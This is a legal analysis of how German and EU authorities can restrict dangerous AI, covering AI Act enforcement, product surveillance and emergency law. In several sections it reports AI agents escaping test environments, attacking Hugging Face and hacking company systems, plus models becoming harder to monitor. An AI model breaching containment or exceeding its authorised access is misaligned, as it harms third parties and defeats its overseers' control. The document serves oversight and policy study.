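# Legal powers to restrict high-risk AI in Germany and the EU: ordinary law and emergency powers

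## Who can act against an AI system, and what separates ordinary law from emergency powers

Three levels of government share the power to stop or limit artificial intelligence (AI) in Germany. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models under Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act. German federal authorities check AI products on the market and protect computer networks, and the sixteen German states run most of the police. Most of these powers are always available, but some apply only in an emergency defined by the German constitution, the Basic Law (Grundgesetz), or by the EU treaties. Many of the rules are older than today's AI models, so how they apply to these models is often still a matter of interpretation as of December 2026.

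Suppose that the federal government comes to believe that a particular model is dangerous, for instance because it can break into the computers that control a power grid. What may the government order, to whom, and under what law? Much depends on the kind of order it has in mind. There are six:

1. Demand information. An authority asks the company for test results, technical documents or an account of an incident, or for access to the model so that its own experts can examine it.
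2. Order safeguards. The model stays available, but the company must change something: block certain requests, say, or admit only customers whose identity it has checked.
3. Stop sale or access. The company must take the product off the market or close it to users in the territory.
4. Stop use by a particular operator. The order goes to a user, such as a hospital or a grid company, which has to switch the tool off while everybody else may carry on.
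5. Cut network access or seize hardware. The state no longer relies on the developer's cooperation. It has an internet provider block the traffic, or it takes the servers.
6. Stop training or testing. The developer must halt its work on a model that may not have a single customer yet.

The list runs roughly from mild to severe, though losing the European market may well cost a company more than losing one server. An authority with the legal power to give one of these orders often cannot give the next.

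### Brussels, Berlin and the states

An EU regulation binds companies and authorities in every member state directly, without a national statute, and overrides conflicting national rules. The AI Act is such a regulation, but it leaves much of the enforcement to the member states. The split between EU and national enforcement follows the distinction between AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is the product or service that people use. ChatGPT is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models. The same model may also be used in a programming assistant and a tool that sorts job applications.

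The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Most AI systems fall to national market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market and can restrict, withdraw or recall them. The KI-MIG, Germany's act implementing the EU AI Act, entered into force on 29 July 2026 and names the German authorities. The main one is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). According to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), it supervises AI in radio equipment and certain systems in sensitive areas, including the management of workers, critical infrastructure and education. In its own field, it also enforces the AI Act's transparency duties and bans on prohibited practices. BaFin, the financial regulator, remains responsible for the financial sector, and the state media authorities for the media sector. A coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur is meant to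 help the other authorities with difficult decisions.

None of these bodies can enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models directly against a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. If a German authority traces a fault in a product back to the model inside it, it can ask the Commission to step in. According to Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, the request must be necessary and proportionate to help the Bundesnetzagentur with its own market surveillance. They also point to a second federal body with powers of its own, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which deals with the security of computer systems, whether or not AI is involved.

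The Basic Law leaves the states every power that it does not give to the federation, including general police law, and each state has its own police statute. The usual threshold for police action is a concrete danger, meaning that harm to a protected interest is sufficiently likely in the individual case. Police law has no separate category for AI, so a police authority would have to establish what harm a server is likely to cause and who is responsible for it, just as it would for a leaking tank. The states also share in supervising AI systems, and they may hand their share over to the Bundesnetzagentur.

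### "High-risk" and "systemic risk"

The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk according to its use, such as hiring or policing, regardless of how capable it is. A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk, while a model that can find unknown security holes in much of the world's software does not qualify on that ability alone.

The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The Indian Express, reporting on a Commission briefing in the summer of 2026, listed dangers that providers of these models have to address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offences, harmful manipulation, and AI acting outside human control. The article called these models "high-risk systems", which is the wrong legal category. Anyone who looks up the Act's rules on high-risk systems in order to stop a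 frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) will find the wrong duties and the wrong authority.

The term "systemic risk" does not cover every danger a government may fear. Pralle and colleagues point out that the definition refers to a significant impact on the Union market and to harm that can spread at scale along the value chain. It does not test the exposure of any single member state, although national security remains each member state's own responsibility. They add that specialised models may create comparable dangers without being general-purpose models. Their example is a genome language model, trained on genetic sequences, that could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. A German ministry worried about such a model might therefore find that the Act's provisions for extreme risks do not apply to it.

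### Three kinds of legal power

Ordinary law consists of powers that a statute or regulation grants at all times, without anyone first declaring an emergency. For example, if a market surveillance authority finds a phone charger that can electrocute its owner, it may order the charger withdrawn from sale. The authority needs evidence, the measure must be proportionate, and the company can challenge it in court.

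A crisis clause is a provision in an ordinary statute that grants extra powers once someone determines that a crisis defined in the statute exists. In March 2020 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, determined that there was an "epidemic situation of national scope" under the Infection Protection Act. This gave the Federal Health Ministry new powers to issue rules on the supply of medicines. The legislature had written the definition of the crisis and could change it by amending the statute.

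Emergency powers are available only in an exceptional situation defined by the constitution or a treaty, usually after a formal decision. Germany's laws on supply in crisis and war (*Sicherstellungs- und Vorsorgegesetze*), most of them from the Cold War, are an example. Once the Bundestag has determined a state of tension, the stage before a state of defence, the government can use these laws to direct how transport companies use their vehicles. The *Eckpunkte zur Novellierung der Sicherstellungs- und Vorsorgegesetze* (2026), a cabinet paper published by the Federal Ministry of Defence (BMVg), classes them as "einfaches Notstandsrecht", emergency law in the form of ordinary statutes. They read much like a crisis clause, but their trigger is set in Article 80a of the Basic Law, which a simple majority cannot change.

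The severity of a measure is therefore not a reliable sign of which kind of law it rests on. A recall under ordinary product law can put a company out of business, while an emergency statute may only require a haulier to take a different route. The three kinds of law differ in who must decide beforehand that the situation is exceptional, and in whether that person or body is free to declare it so.

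### The events of 2026

For a long time, the question of how to stop an AI model was mostly theoretical. In July 2026, agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself) running on an OpenAI test model left a laboratory environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The BSI has since examined the case, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*, a blog report on two government answers to parliament. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both developers had informed the Commission before going public, according to Commission officials cited in The Indian Express. Then an OpenAI agent gained access to a public statistics portal connected to the Australian health system. Karsten Wildberger, the federal minister for digital affairs,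 called that incident "very worrying", according to the September agency report *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*.

The attack on Hugging Face and the three intrusions by Claude models all began in tests. An order to stop sales or an order to a hospital to switch off its chatbot would not have helped in either case. The measures that might have helped are the first and last on the list, which are obtaining information early and halting the testing itself. Whether the AI Act covers a model still being tested is disputed.

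Germany had meanwhile begun to build a body that could at least understand such models. On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, a committee of ministers under the Chancellor, decided to found an AI safety institute. One reason was that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found security holes that had gone unnoticed for decades in some programs, and the federal government at first had no access to the model, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. Wildberger wanted the institute to test such models quickly and advise the government. It started work in Berlin at the end of August as AISI Deutschland. Its core consists of staff and structures at two existing authorities. The BSI handles security (protection against attack and misuse) and the Bundesnetzagentur handles safety (protection against unintended failures), according to the agency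 report *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*.

The institute cannot give any of the six orders. According to Pralle and colleagues, its mandate is purely non-regulatory, and it depends on developers voluntarily letting it examine their models. They warn that because both parent authorities have enforcement powers, developers may fear that whatever they show the institute will soon reach a regulator. They suggest that the institute pass on only general findings about risks and keep details about individual developers confidential. That would probably win it more access, but the first German officials to learn of a dangerous model might then be unable to give specifics to the colleagues who could act. Pralle and colleagues accept this drawback because they think the institute would learn little without developers' trust.

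Its eventual legal form is still open. They favour a limited company in federal ownership, mainly because it could pay experts competitive salaries. Such a company would be even less able to give orders, since under German law a private-law body can exercise public authority only where a statute entrusts it with doing so. Thomas Jarzombek, parliamentary state secretary in the digital ministry, told the Bundestag in September that he wanted a team that would also help and "fend off", rather than a classic authority, according to *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*. He did not make clear what fending off would involve.

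*Nationaler Sicherheitsrat will KI-Sicherheitsinstitut gründen* (2026), a news agency's account of the meeting, reports that the National Security Council itself decided to review the supply laws, which concern essential goods and infrastructure for the population and the armed forces. The Rhein-Zeitung also lists the review as a separate decision. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) instead describes examining laws for crises as a task for the new institute, which appears to be a mistake. The Council could not have created new powers over AI companies by its own decision, because an order to a company needs a basis in statute. The Council's rules, reproduced in a Bundestag printed paper, cover only who decides within the government. They let the Council make a final decision only where neither the Basic Law nor a federal statute requires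 the whole government to decide.

The review seems to have progressed quickly. On 1 July the cabinet adopted key points for reforming the supply laws, although the paper traces the reform to the coalition agreement, not to the Council's decision. The government wants to examine whether the laws can apply earlier, within the limits of the Basic Law, and which minimum measures should be permanently available, even without an emergency. It also expects to extend several of the laws to software and IT services, and aims to get the bills through cabinet by 2027. The BMVg paper does not mention AI. No official has said whether "software" would include AI models, but the purpose of these laws is to maintain supplies when the market fails. On that reading, they might one day help a government secure access to a model, but would be poorly suited to shutting one down.

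The safety of advanced AI is now before the Bundestag's committees. The Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026) reports that the government conceded in October that it needs more research on the subject. On 13 November the Bundestag held its first debate on a motion from the Greens, an opposition party. The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the motion calls for binding safety requirements for autonomous systems and for systems that develop other AI. It also calls for an examination of how such systems could be interrupted and safely shut down in an emergency. That is first a question for engineers, but the law offers several possible answers to who would have the right to order a shutdown.

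One answer is that the AI Act suffices if the Commission uses it. The Social Democrats come close to this position, having told the broadcaster ZDF that they rely on the existing EU rules and on putting them into practice, according to Hahn in *Braucht KI eine internationale Aufsichtsbehörde?* Another answer looks to the regulators of products, data and platforms, who can act against a particular use without having to judge the whole model. A third relies on German police, cyber-security and foreign trade powers, which depend on the danger rather than on the AI Act's categories. The far-right AfD goes further towards national law than any of these and wants to replace the European rules with German ones, according to Hahn. A fourth answer is that a severe enough case would overwhelm every ordinary authority, and Germany would have to fall back on the emergency provisions of the Basic Law.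 The European version of this answer gives the decision to the EU institutions, since a model available in one member state is usually available in all of them. Finally, those who find ordinary law too slow and constitutional emergency powers too drastic want parliament to write a crisis clause for AI in advance.

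## The case that the AI Act suffices: the Commission's powers over AI models

In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology and security, said that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that slip out of control. She argued that the AI Act's rules cover the whole life cycle of a model, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In June she had said that the Act's technology-neutral rules already cover AI agents, as reported in Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). In July, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she had called the Act the "world's strongest framework" against the risks of advanced AI and noted that developers must evaluate such models before placing them on the EU market.

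The main attraction of this position is that a single authority, the Commission, has legal powers over the developers themselves (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, European Parliament research service). Supporters often compare this with Britain, whose AI Security Institute published tests of Claude Mythos within six days but depends on developers' goodwill. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises an argument by an analyst named Farrell that the AI Office has a legal basis to seek some oversight of Mythos if Anthropic plans to deploy it in the EU.

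### Which models the rules cover

The Commission's strongest powers concern general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them once its developer has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations such as multiplications) to train it. According to PPC Land (2026), the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose from 10²³ operations, a hundredth of that threshold, if it can generate language or images.

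A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it took less computation to train. The criteria the Commission lists include evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. Designation will matter more as training becomes more efficient, because developers may then reach dangerous capabilities without reaching the threshold.

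### What developers must do

Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The provider must:

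- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, its release or its use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Developers who publish a model under an open licence still have these four duties, as Arab 48 notes. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

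Article 55 does not define how fast "without undue delay" is or how much risk is too much. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Tech Policy Press reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security and Meta did not sign.

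Under that chapter, a signatory must send the AI Office a first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- ten days for a death;
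- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

While the incident remains unresolved, an update is due at least every four weeks. A final report follows within sixty days of its resolution.

The Code also allows a signatory to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the signatory has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce the risks, which may mean withholding the model, restricting access or taking it off the market. Because the rule covers development, it could stop a dangerous model before it has any customers. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them itself. Breaking the Code is also not an offence in itself, so to impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the developer's conduct breached the Act.

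### How the Commission learns about a dangerous model

In addition to developers' own reports, Article 90 lets a scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must give facts and reasons. It allows the Commission to use its powers to investigate, but does not itself restrict the model. The panel has sixty members, appointed in June 2026. The Commission called a special meeting on 9 October to discuss losses of control, the difficulty of monitoring newer models, and AI that improves AI. The Commission's published accounts of the panel's meetings mention no qualified alert.

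Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider, and people who work for a provider can report violations through a confidential channel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A German software firm that finds a serious fault in an American model could therefore complain directly to the Commission.

Article 91 then allows the Commission to demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make such a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

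Documents may not be enough to assess a model, particularly what it can do when somebody tries to misuse it. Article 92 therefore allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The office can do this if the documents do not show whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. In the second case, it does not need to suspect that the provider has broken a rule.

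According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission set out the details on 20 July 2026 in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which entered into force on 10 August. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means and the deadline. It can cover source code, model weights and the servers that run the model, and it can give evaluators as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, so that the provider cannot study the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

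A Dutch business association, AI & Partners, objected to the draft in March. According to PPC Land, the association argued that employee-level access was an inconsistent standard because it depends on how each company organises itself, and that providers could not contest the terms before having to comply. The final regulation still allows for employee-level access but requires that access be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

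Some news reports, such as Fortune (2026), say the Commission reserves the right to interview employees during investigations. A law-firm article on Mondaq places interviews and inspections of premises elsewhere in the Act, under the powers over AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, including systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Officials may therefore be able to inspect a company's premises when investigating its chatbot, but Articles 91 and 92 contain no power to search its offices when investigating the model itself.

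### Is a "request" to withdraw a model an order?

If an evaluation confirms the danger, the Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request under Article 93 that the provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, put safeguards in place, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Of the six measures a government might want, this covers safeguards and an end to sales. The request can only go to the provider, so the Commission cannot use Article 93 to tell a hospital to stop using a model or an internet company to block it.

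A Commission request under Article 93 comes close to an order in legal effect, because a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine under Article 101. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an official answer for companies, the Commission uses both terms, writing of "requiring" safeguards and "requesting" a withdrawal. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to adopt a formal decision when it wants access to a model, but contains no such rule for ordinary measures under Article 93. A careful Commission would still issue a reasoned decision, so that no provider could later claim to have received only advice. If a provider refuses to withdraw a model, however, the Commission cannot carry out the withdrawal itself, because Article 93 does not let it seize weights or shut down a server.

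The Commission can request safeguards only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. For a restriction, withdrawal or recall, the text requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Taken literally, this means the Commission could ask a company to take a model off the market without first evaluating it, even though it would need an evaluation to request a safeguard such as a better filter.

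No court has interpreted this provision yet. The general EU principle of proportionality would probably close most of the gap, because the Commission would have to explain why milder safeguards would not suffice, and it could hardly do so without solid evidence about the model. An evaluation is the obvious source of such evidence, though an undisputed incident report might also serve. In an urgent case, the missing condition would help the Commission.

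Another oddity in the drafting is that the Commission may request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 but not with Article 55, which contains the safety duties. It can fine a provider for breaching Article 55, but to get the provider to correct its conduct, it has to request safeguards after an evaluation or use its power to restrict the model.

Recalling a model also differs from recalling a car. A company that runs its model on its own servers can close access within hours. If it has published the weights, anybody may have copied them, and removing the download page does not delete those copies. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* cites Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model with open weights, as complicating enforcement.

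The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers safeguards, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end a case by promising to change their behaviour. This approach can produce a result without years of litigation, but he warns that vague assurances would teach developers that the office avoids confrontation. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its binding commitments.

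Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must state its reasons and name the available remedies. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases it may act first and hear the provider soon afterwards.

### Fines and urgent measures

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This ceiling applies whether the provider breaks the Act's rules on models, fails to provide correct information, refuses a requested measure or denies access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 does not contain one. Those figures probably come from Article 99, which, as Mondaq explains, applies them to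 misleading information about AI systems given to national authorities and testing bodies.

For a company as large as Alphabet, a fine of 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion, by Christoph's estimate. That should make most companies cooperate. It is less certain to work on a developer that expects to earn more than the fine from a few months of sales, or on one with no assets in Europe.

For such cases, legislators often provide periodic penalties, which grow each day a company refuses to comply. The AI Act is unclear about whether the Commission can impose them. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation sets time limits for imposing and collecting one, but neither text expressly gives the Commission the power to impose it or specifies a rate. A daily penalty on OpenAI would therefore be open to a legal challenge,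 which the Commission might well lose. The Commission can, however, consider the length of an infringement when it sets an ordinary fine.

A fine also takes time, because the Commission has to open proceedings, send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days (14 in the draft) for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can ask to see the file. These steps need not delay a withdrawal, because the Commission may use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 before it opens proceedings.

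The implementing regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. Before opening proceedings, the Commission may issue a decision ordering a provider to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination. This is the closest the Act's rules come to an emergency power, although it is still ordinary law.

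However, the Commission could not order an interim measure because of danger alone, without some sign of an infringement. Suppose a provider has evaluated its model carefully, reported everything and installed every safeguard that experts recommended, and the model still turns out to be dangerous. The Commission would probably argue that a serious remaining risk shows a failure to reduce risk under Article 55, but the provider could reply that the Act does not require perfect safety. The ordinary power to request a withdrawal under Article 93 avoids this difficulty because it does not expressly require an infringement.

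The Commission may also have lacked the power to create interim measures. The AI Act authorised it to regulate how evaluations work and what safeguards apply before a fine. An implementing regulation can fill in such details but cannot add a new power to the law it implements. The best defence is that the power already existed. Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict a model and Article 94 allows urgent action before a hearing, so the regulation could be read as merely combining the two. That reading would also help justify fines for defying interim measures, because Article 101 penalises failure to comply with a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures. Neither reading has yet come before a court.

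### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after it received its enforcement powers. According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered safety, including how companies secure their models, whether independent experts evaluate them, and how the companies monitor them after release, while the other covered copyright and training data. Virkkunen said in October that the safety questions had gone to about ten companies and the copyright questions to about twenty, as reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq gives a figure of more than thirty for the copyright set alone, but this appears to be the total for both sets.

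On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The scientific panel helped write the questions. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had since changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies replied on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et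 Anthropic après les piratages* on KultureGeek, a small French technology site.

A formal case that can end in a fine begins only when the Commission opens proceedings, and by early December it had not opened any against the two companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 17 October, citing Euronews, that the AI Office was investigating them. This was true in the everyday sense that officials were asking questions and studying the answers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

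The AI Act exempts some research and testing before release. Lawyers disagree about how far that exemption protects a developer whose test model attacks somebody else's computers, and the case will test this as well as the companies' conduct. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

### Staff, access and trust in developers

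Critics doubt that the AI Office can use such wide powers. At the end of July, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people, according to The Next Web. In May, five members of the European Parliament had warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks. Christoph reports that the organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

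According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen said in reply to a parliamentary question that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. At the end of July, Fortune reported that another 38 people would join. The office can also appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, to carry out evaluations. These resources may be enough to examine a handful of models thoroughly. It would be much harder to monitor about ten leading developers continuously while also conducting cases against some of them, and outside experts are scarce too.

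The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without gaining access to its Claude Mythos model. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered access to its own cybersecurity model. The Commission's spokesperson avoided the question of whether it had requested access to Mythos.

A Commission spokesperson told Brussels Signal (2026) that once its powers started in August, it would "ensure to receive, if needed, model access". This is a fair reply to the complaint about May, when the Commission could only ask. But by early December it had made no public use of the new power, and by its own account it had gone no further than written questions in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks on compliance and to use formal powers if they fail. That approach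 suits a company that is late with its documents. For a model that can break into a power grid, the office would need to set a limit in advance on how many days the talks can last.

The most serious objection is that the Commission relies on what developers say about themselves. A developer calculates its own training computation, tests its own model, decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports its own incidents. In November 2026 three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this point in an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example on computation and test results. According to Uuk, they also call on it to follow up the requests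 for information with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. The signatories accept much of Virkkunen's case but complain that the Commission has not yet acted on it, and they do not ask for new emergency powers.

Developers that give false or incomplete answers can face the full fine. In its August requests, the Commission asked specifically about independent evaluation. According to TVN24, Virkkunen said the Commission had sent guidance on how such evaluations should work because the models had become so hard to assess. If a company's claims look doubtful, officials can demand access to the model and test it themselves.

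Those checks work best when the Commission already knows which model to examine. After OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The Commission says OpenAI had told it beforehand, so his complaint may apply only to parliament. But Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. The Code's five-day deadline does not help when a company is unaware of an incident, because it starts only when the company finds out.

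## The case for regulators of products, data and platforms

The Commission learns about dangerous models largely from the companies that build them. Regulators of products, personal data and online platforms usually start with a complaint from somebody who has used a product or been harmed by it. They can order the company to change or withdraw that product without judging everything the model inside it might do. If a chatbot tells children to stop taking their medicine, an authority has to show what the chatbot does and which rule this breaks, but it does not need to know how much computation went into the training.

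On this view, existing authorities can already order most of the restrictions a government might want. Germany's KI-MIG leaves authorities all the powers they have under other statutes (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The Bundesnetzagentur calls Germany's model of supervision a hybrid approach, in which the body with the most relevant expertise takes charge.

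### From a complaint to a ban

Articles 79 to 83 of the AI Act set out how a national market surveillance authority can stop an AI system. For example, it can act against a system that breaches a new prohibition in Article 5, which lists banned practices. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has covered systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), bars providers from marketing systems intended to generate such material. It also bars them from marketing systems for which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless they have reasonable safeguards in place.

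Suppose that a company in Leipzig sells an image generator that runs on another developer's model, and that a simple request is enough to undress a photograph of a neighbour. The neighbour complains to the Bundesnetzagentur. The procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Article 79* and, for the last step, in Article 81, has five stages:

1. The authority evaluates the system if it has sufficient reason to believe that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act sets no deadline for this.
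2. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must order the company without undue delay to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority chooses the deadline, which may not exceed 15 working days and may have to be shorter under the law for a particular type of product.
3. If the company does not do enough in that time, the authority bans or restricts the system on the German market, or has it withdrawn or recalled. It notifies the Commission and the other member states without undue delay.
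4. The Commission and the other states' authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns an Article 5 ban. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other states must restrict the system too.
5. If somebody objects, the Commission consults both sides and decides whether the national measure is justified. It has six months from the original notification, or 60 days in an Article 5 case.

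The company normally has at least ten working days to comment before the second-stage order. If it also takes the full 15 days for corrections, about five weeks pass between the end of the evaluation and a German ban. In an urgent case, the authority can skip this hearing and set a deadline of a day or two. The ban then applies in Germany while the other states and the Commission consider it, although a legal challenge may suspend it.

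The procedure begins with a risk, but an order under Article 79 also requires a breach of the Act. Recital 157, which SpringLex reproduces, lists the systems the legislature had in mind: high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that present a risk and violate the transparency rules. A general assistant does not fall into any of these groups merely because it is very good at finding security holes.

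Articles 80 and 83 cover special cases. Article 80 lets an authority check a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk, and order the provider to comply if the claim is wrong. Article 83 covers formal faults, such as a missing CE marking (the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules) or missing technical documents. If the fault persists, the authority can take the system off the market.

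Article 82 comes closest to a rule against dangerous AI as such. It applies to a high-risk system that complies with the whole Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, so compliance would not be a defence. According to the European Commission's *Article 82*, the authority must require the company to remove the risk. The authority must also immediately inform the Commission, which reviews the measure without a fixed deadline.

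### What product law lets an authority order

The AI Act takes most of its enforcement tools from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Article 14 of that regulation lets an authority demand documents and access to software, inspect premises without notice, and obtain samples under a false identity. The KI-MIG adapts these powers to products that exist only online. Officials may inspect and test a system through a programming interface or other remote access, and may bring in outside technicians. They could, for example, open an ordinary customer account and try to make a chatbot misbehave before the company knows it is being investigated. They may enter business premises during business hours, and at other times only to prevent urgent dangers.

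Article 16 lists the corrections an authority can require. The company may have to remove the risk, meet conditions before it sells the product, warn users, withdraw or recall the product, or make it inoperable. For a chatbot, this could mean better filters, identity checks, or closing the service to users in Germany. The AI Act extends these rules to companies and public bodies that use an AI system, so an authority can also issue orders to a hospital or a grid company.

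Article 19 concerns serious risks, meaning those so likely or so severe that they call for rapid intervention, even if the harm would come later. If no other effective measure would remove such a risk, the authority must ensure that the product leaves the market. The KI-MIG refers to Articles 14 and 16 but does not mention Article 19. The omission should make no difference in practice, because the EU regulation binds German authorities directly.

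The last power listed in Article 14 is the most far-reaching. If nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, the authority can require a company to take down online content about the product or display a warning. If the company refuses, the authority can have internet companies restrict access to the "online interface". The regulation defines this as software, including websites and apps, through which a company gives customers access to its products, and a chatbot fits that description well. Product law therefore includes half of the fifth measure on the list of six, cutting network access. It contains no general power to seize a developer's servers or to stop the training of a model that is not part of any product.

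### Who holds these powers in Germany

Section 2 of the KI-MIG makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible unless the act names another authority, as it often does. Authorities that already supervise medical devices, toys or lifts, many of which are state authorities, also supervise AI connected with those products. BaFin is responsible for AI directly connected with the regulated business of the financial firms it supervises. The act lists 25 categories of such firms, from payment institutions and insurers to crowdfunding platforms. BaFin's responsibility depends on what the AI does, so it covers a bank's program for approving loans but presumably not a tool that plans shifts in the bank's canteen.

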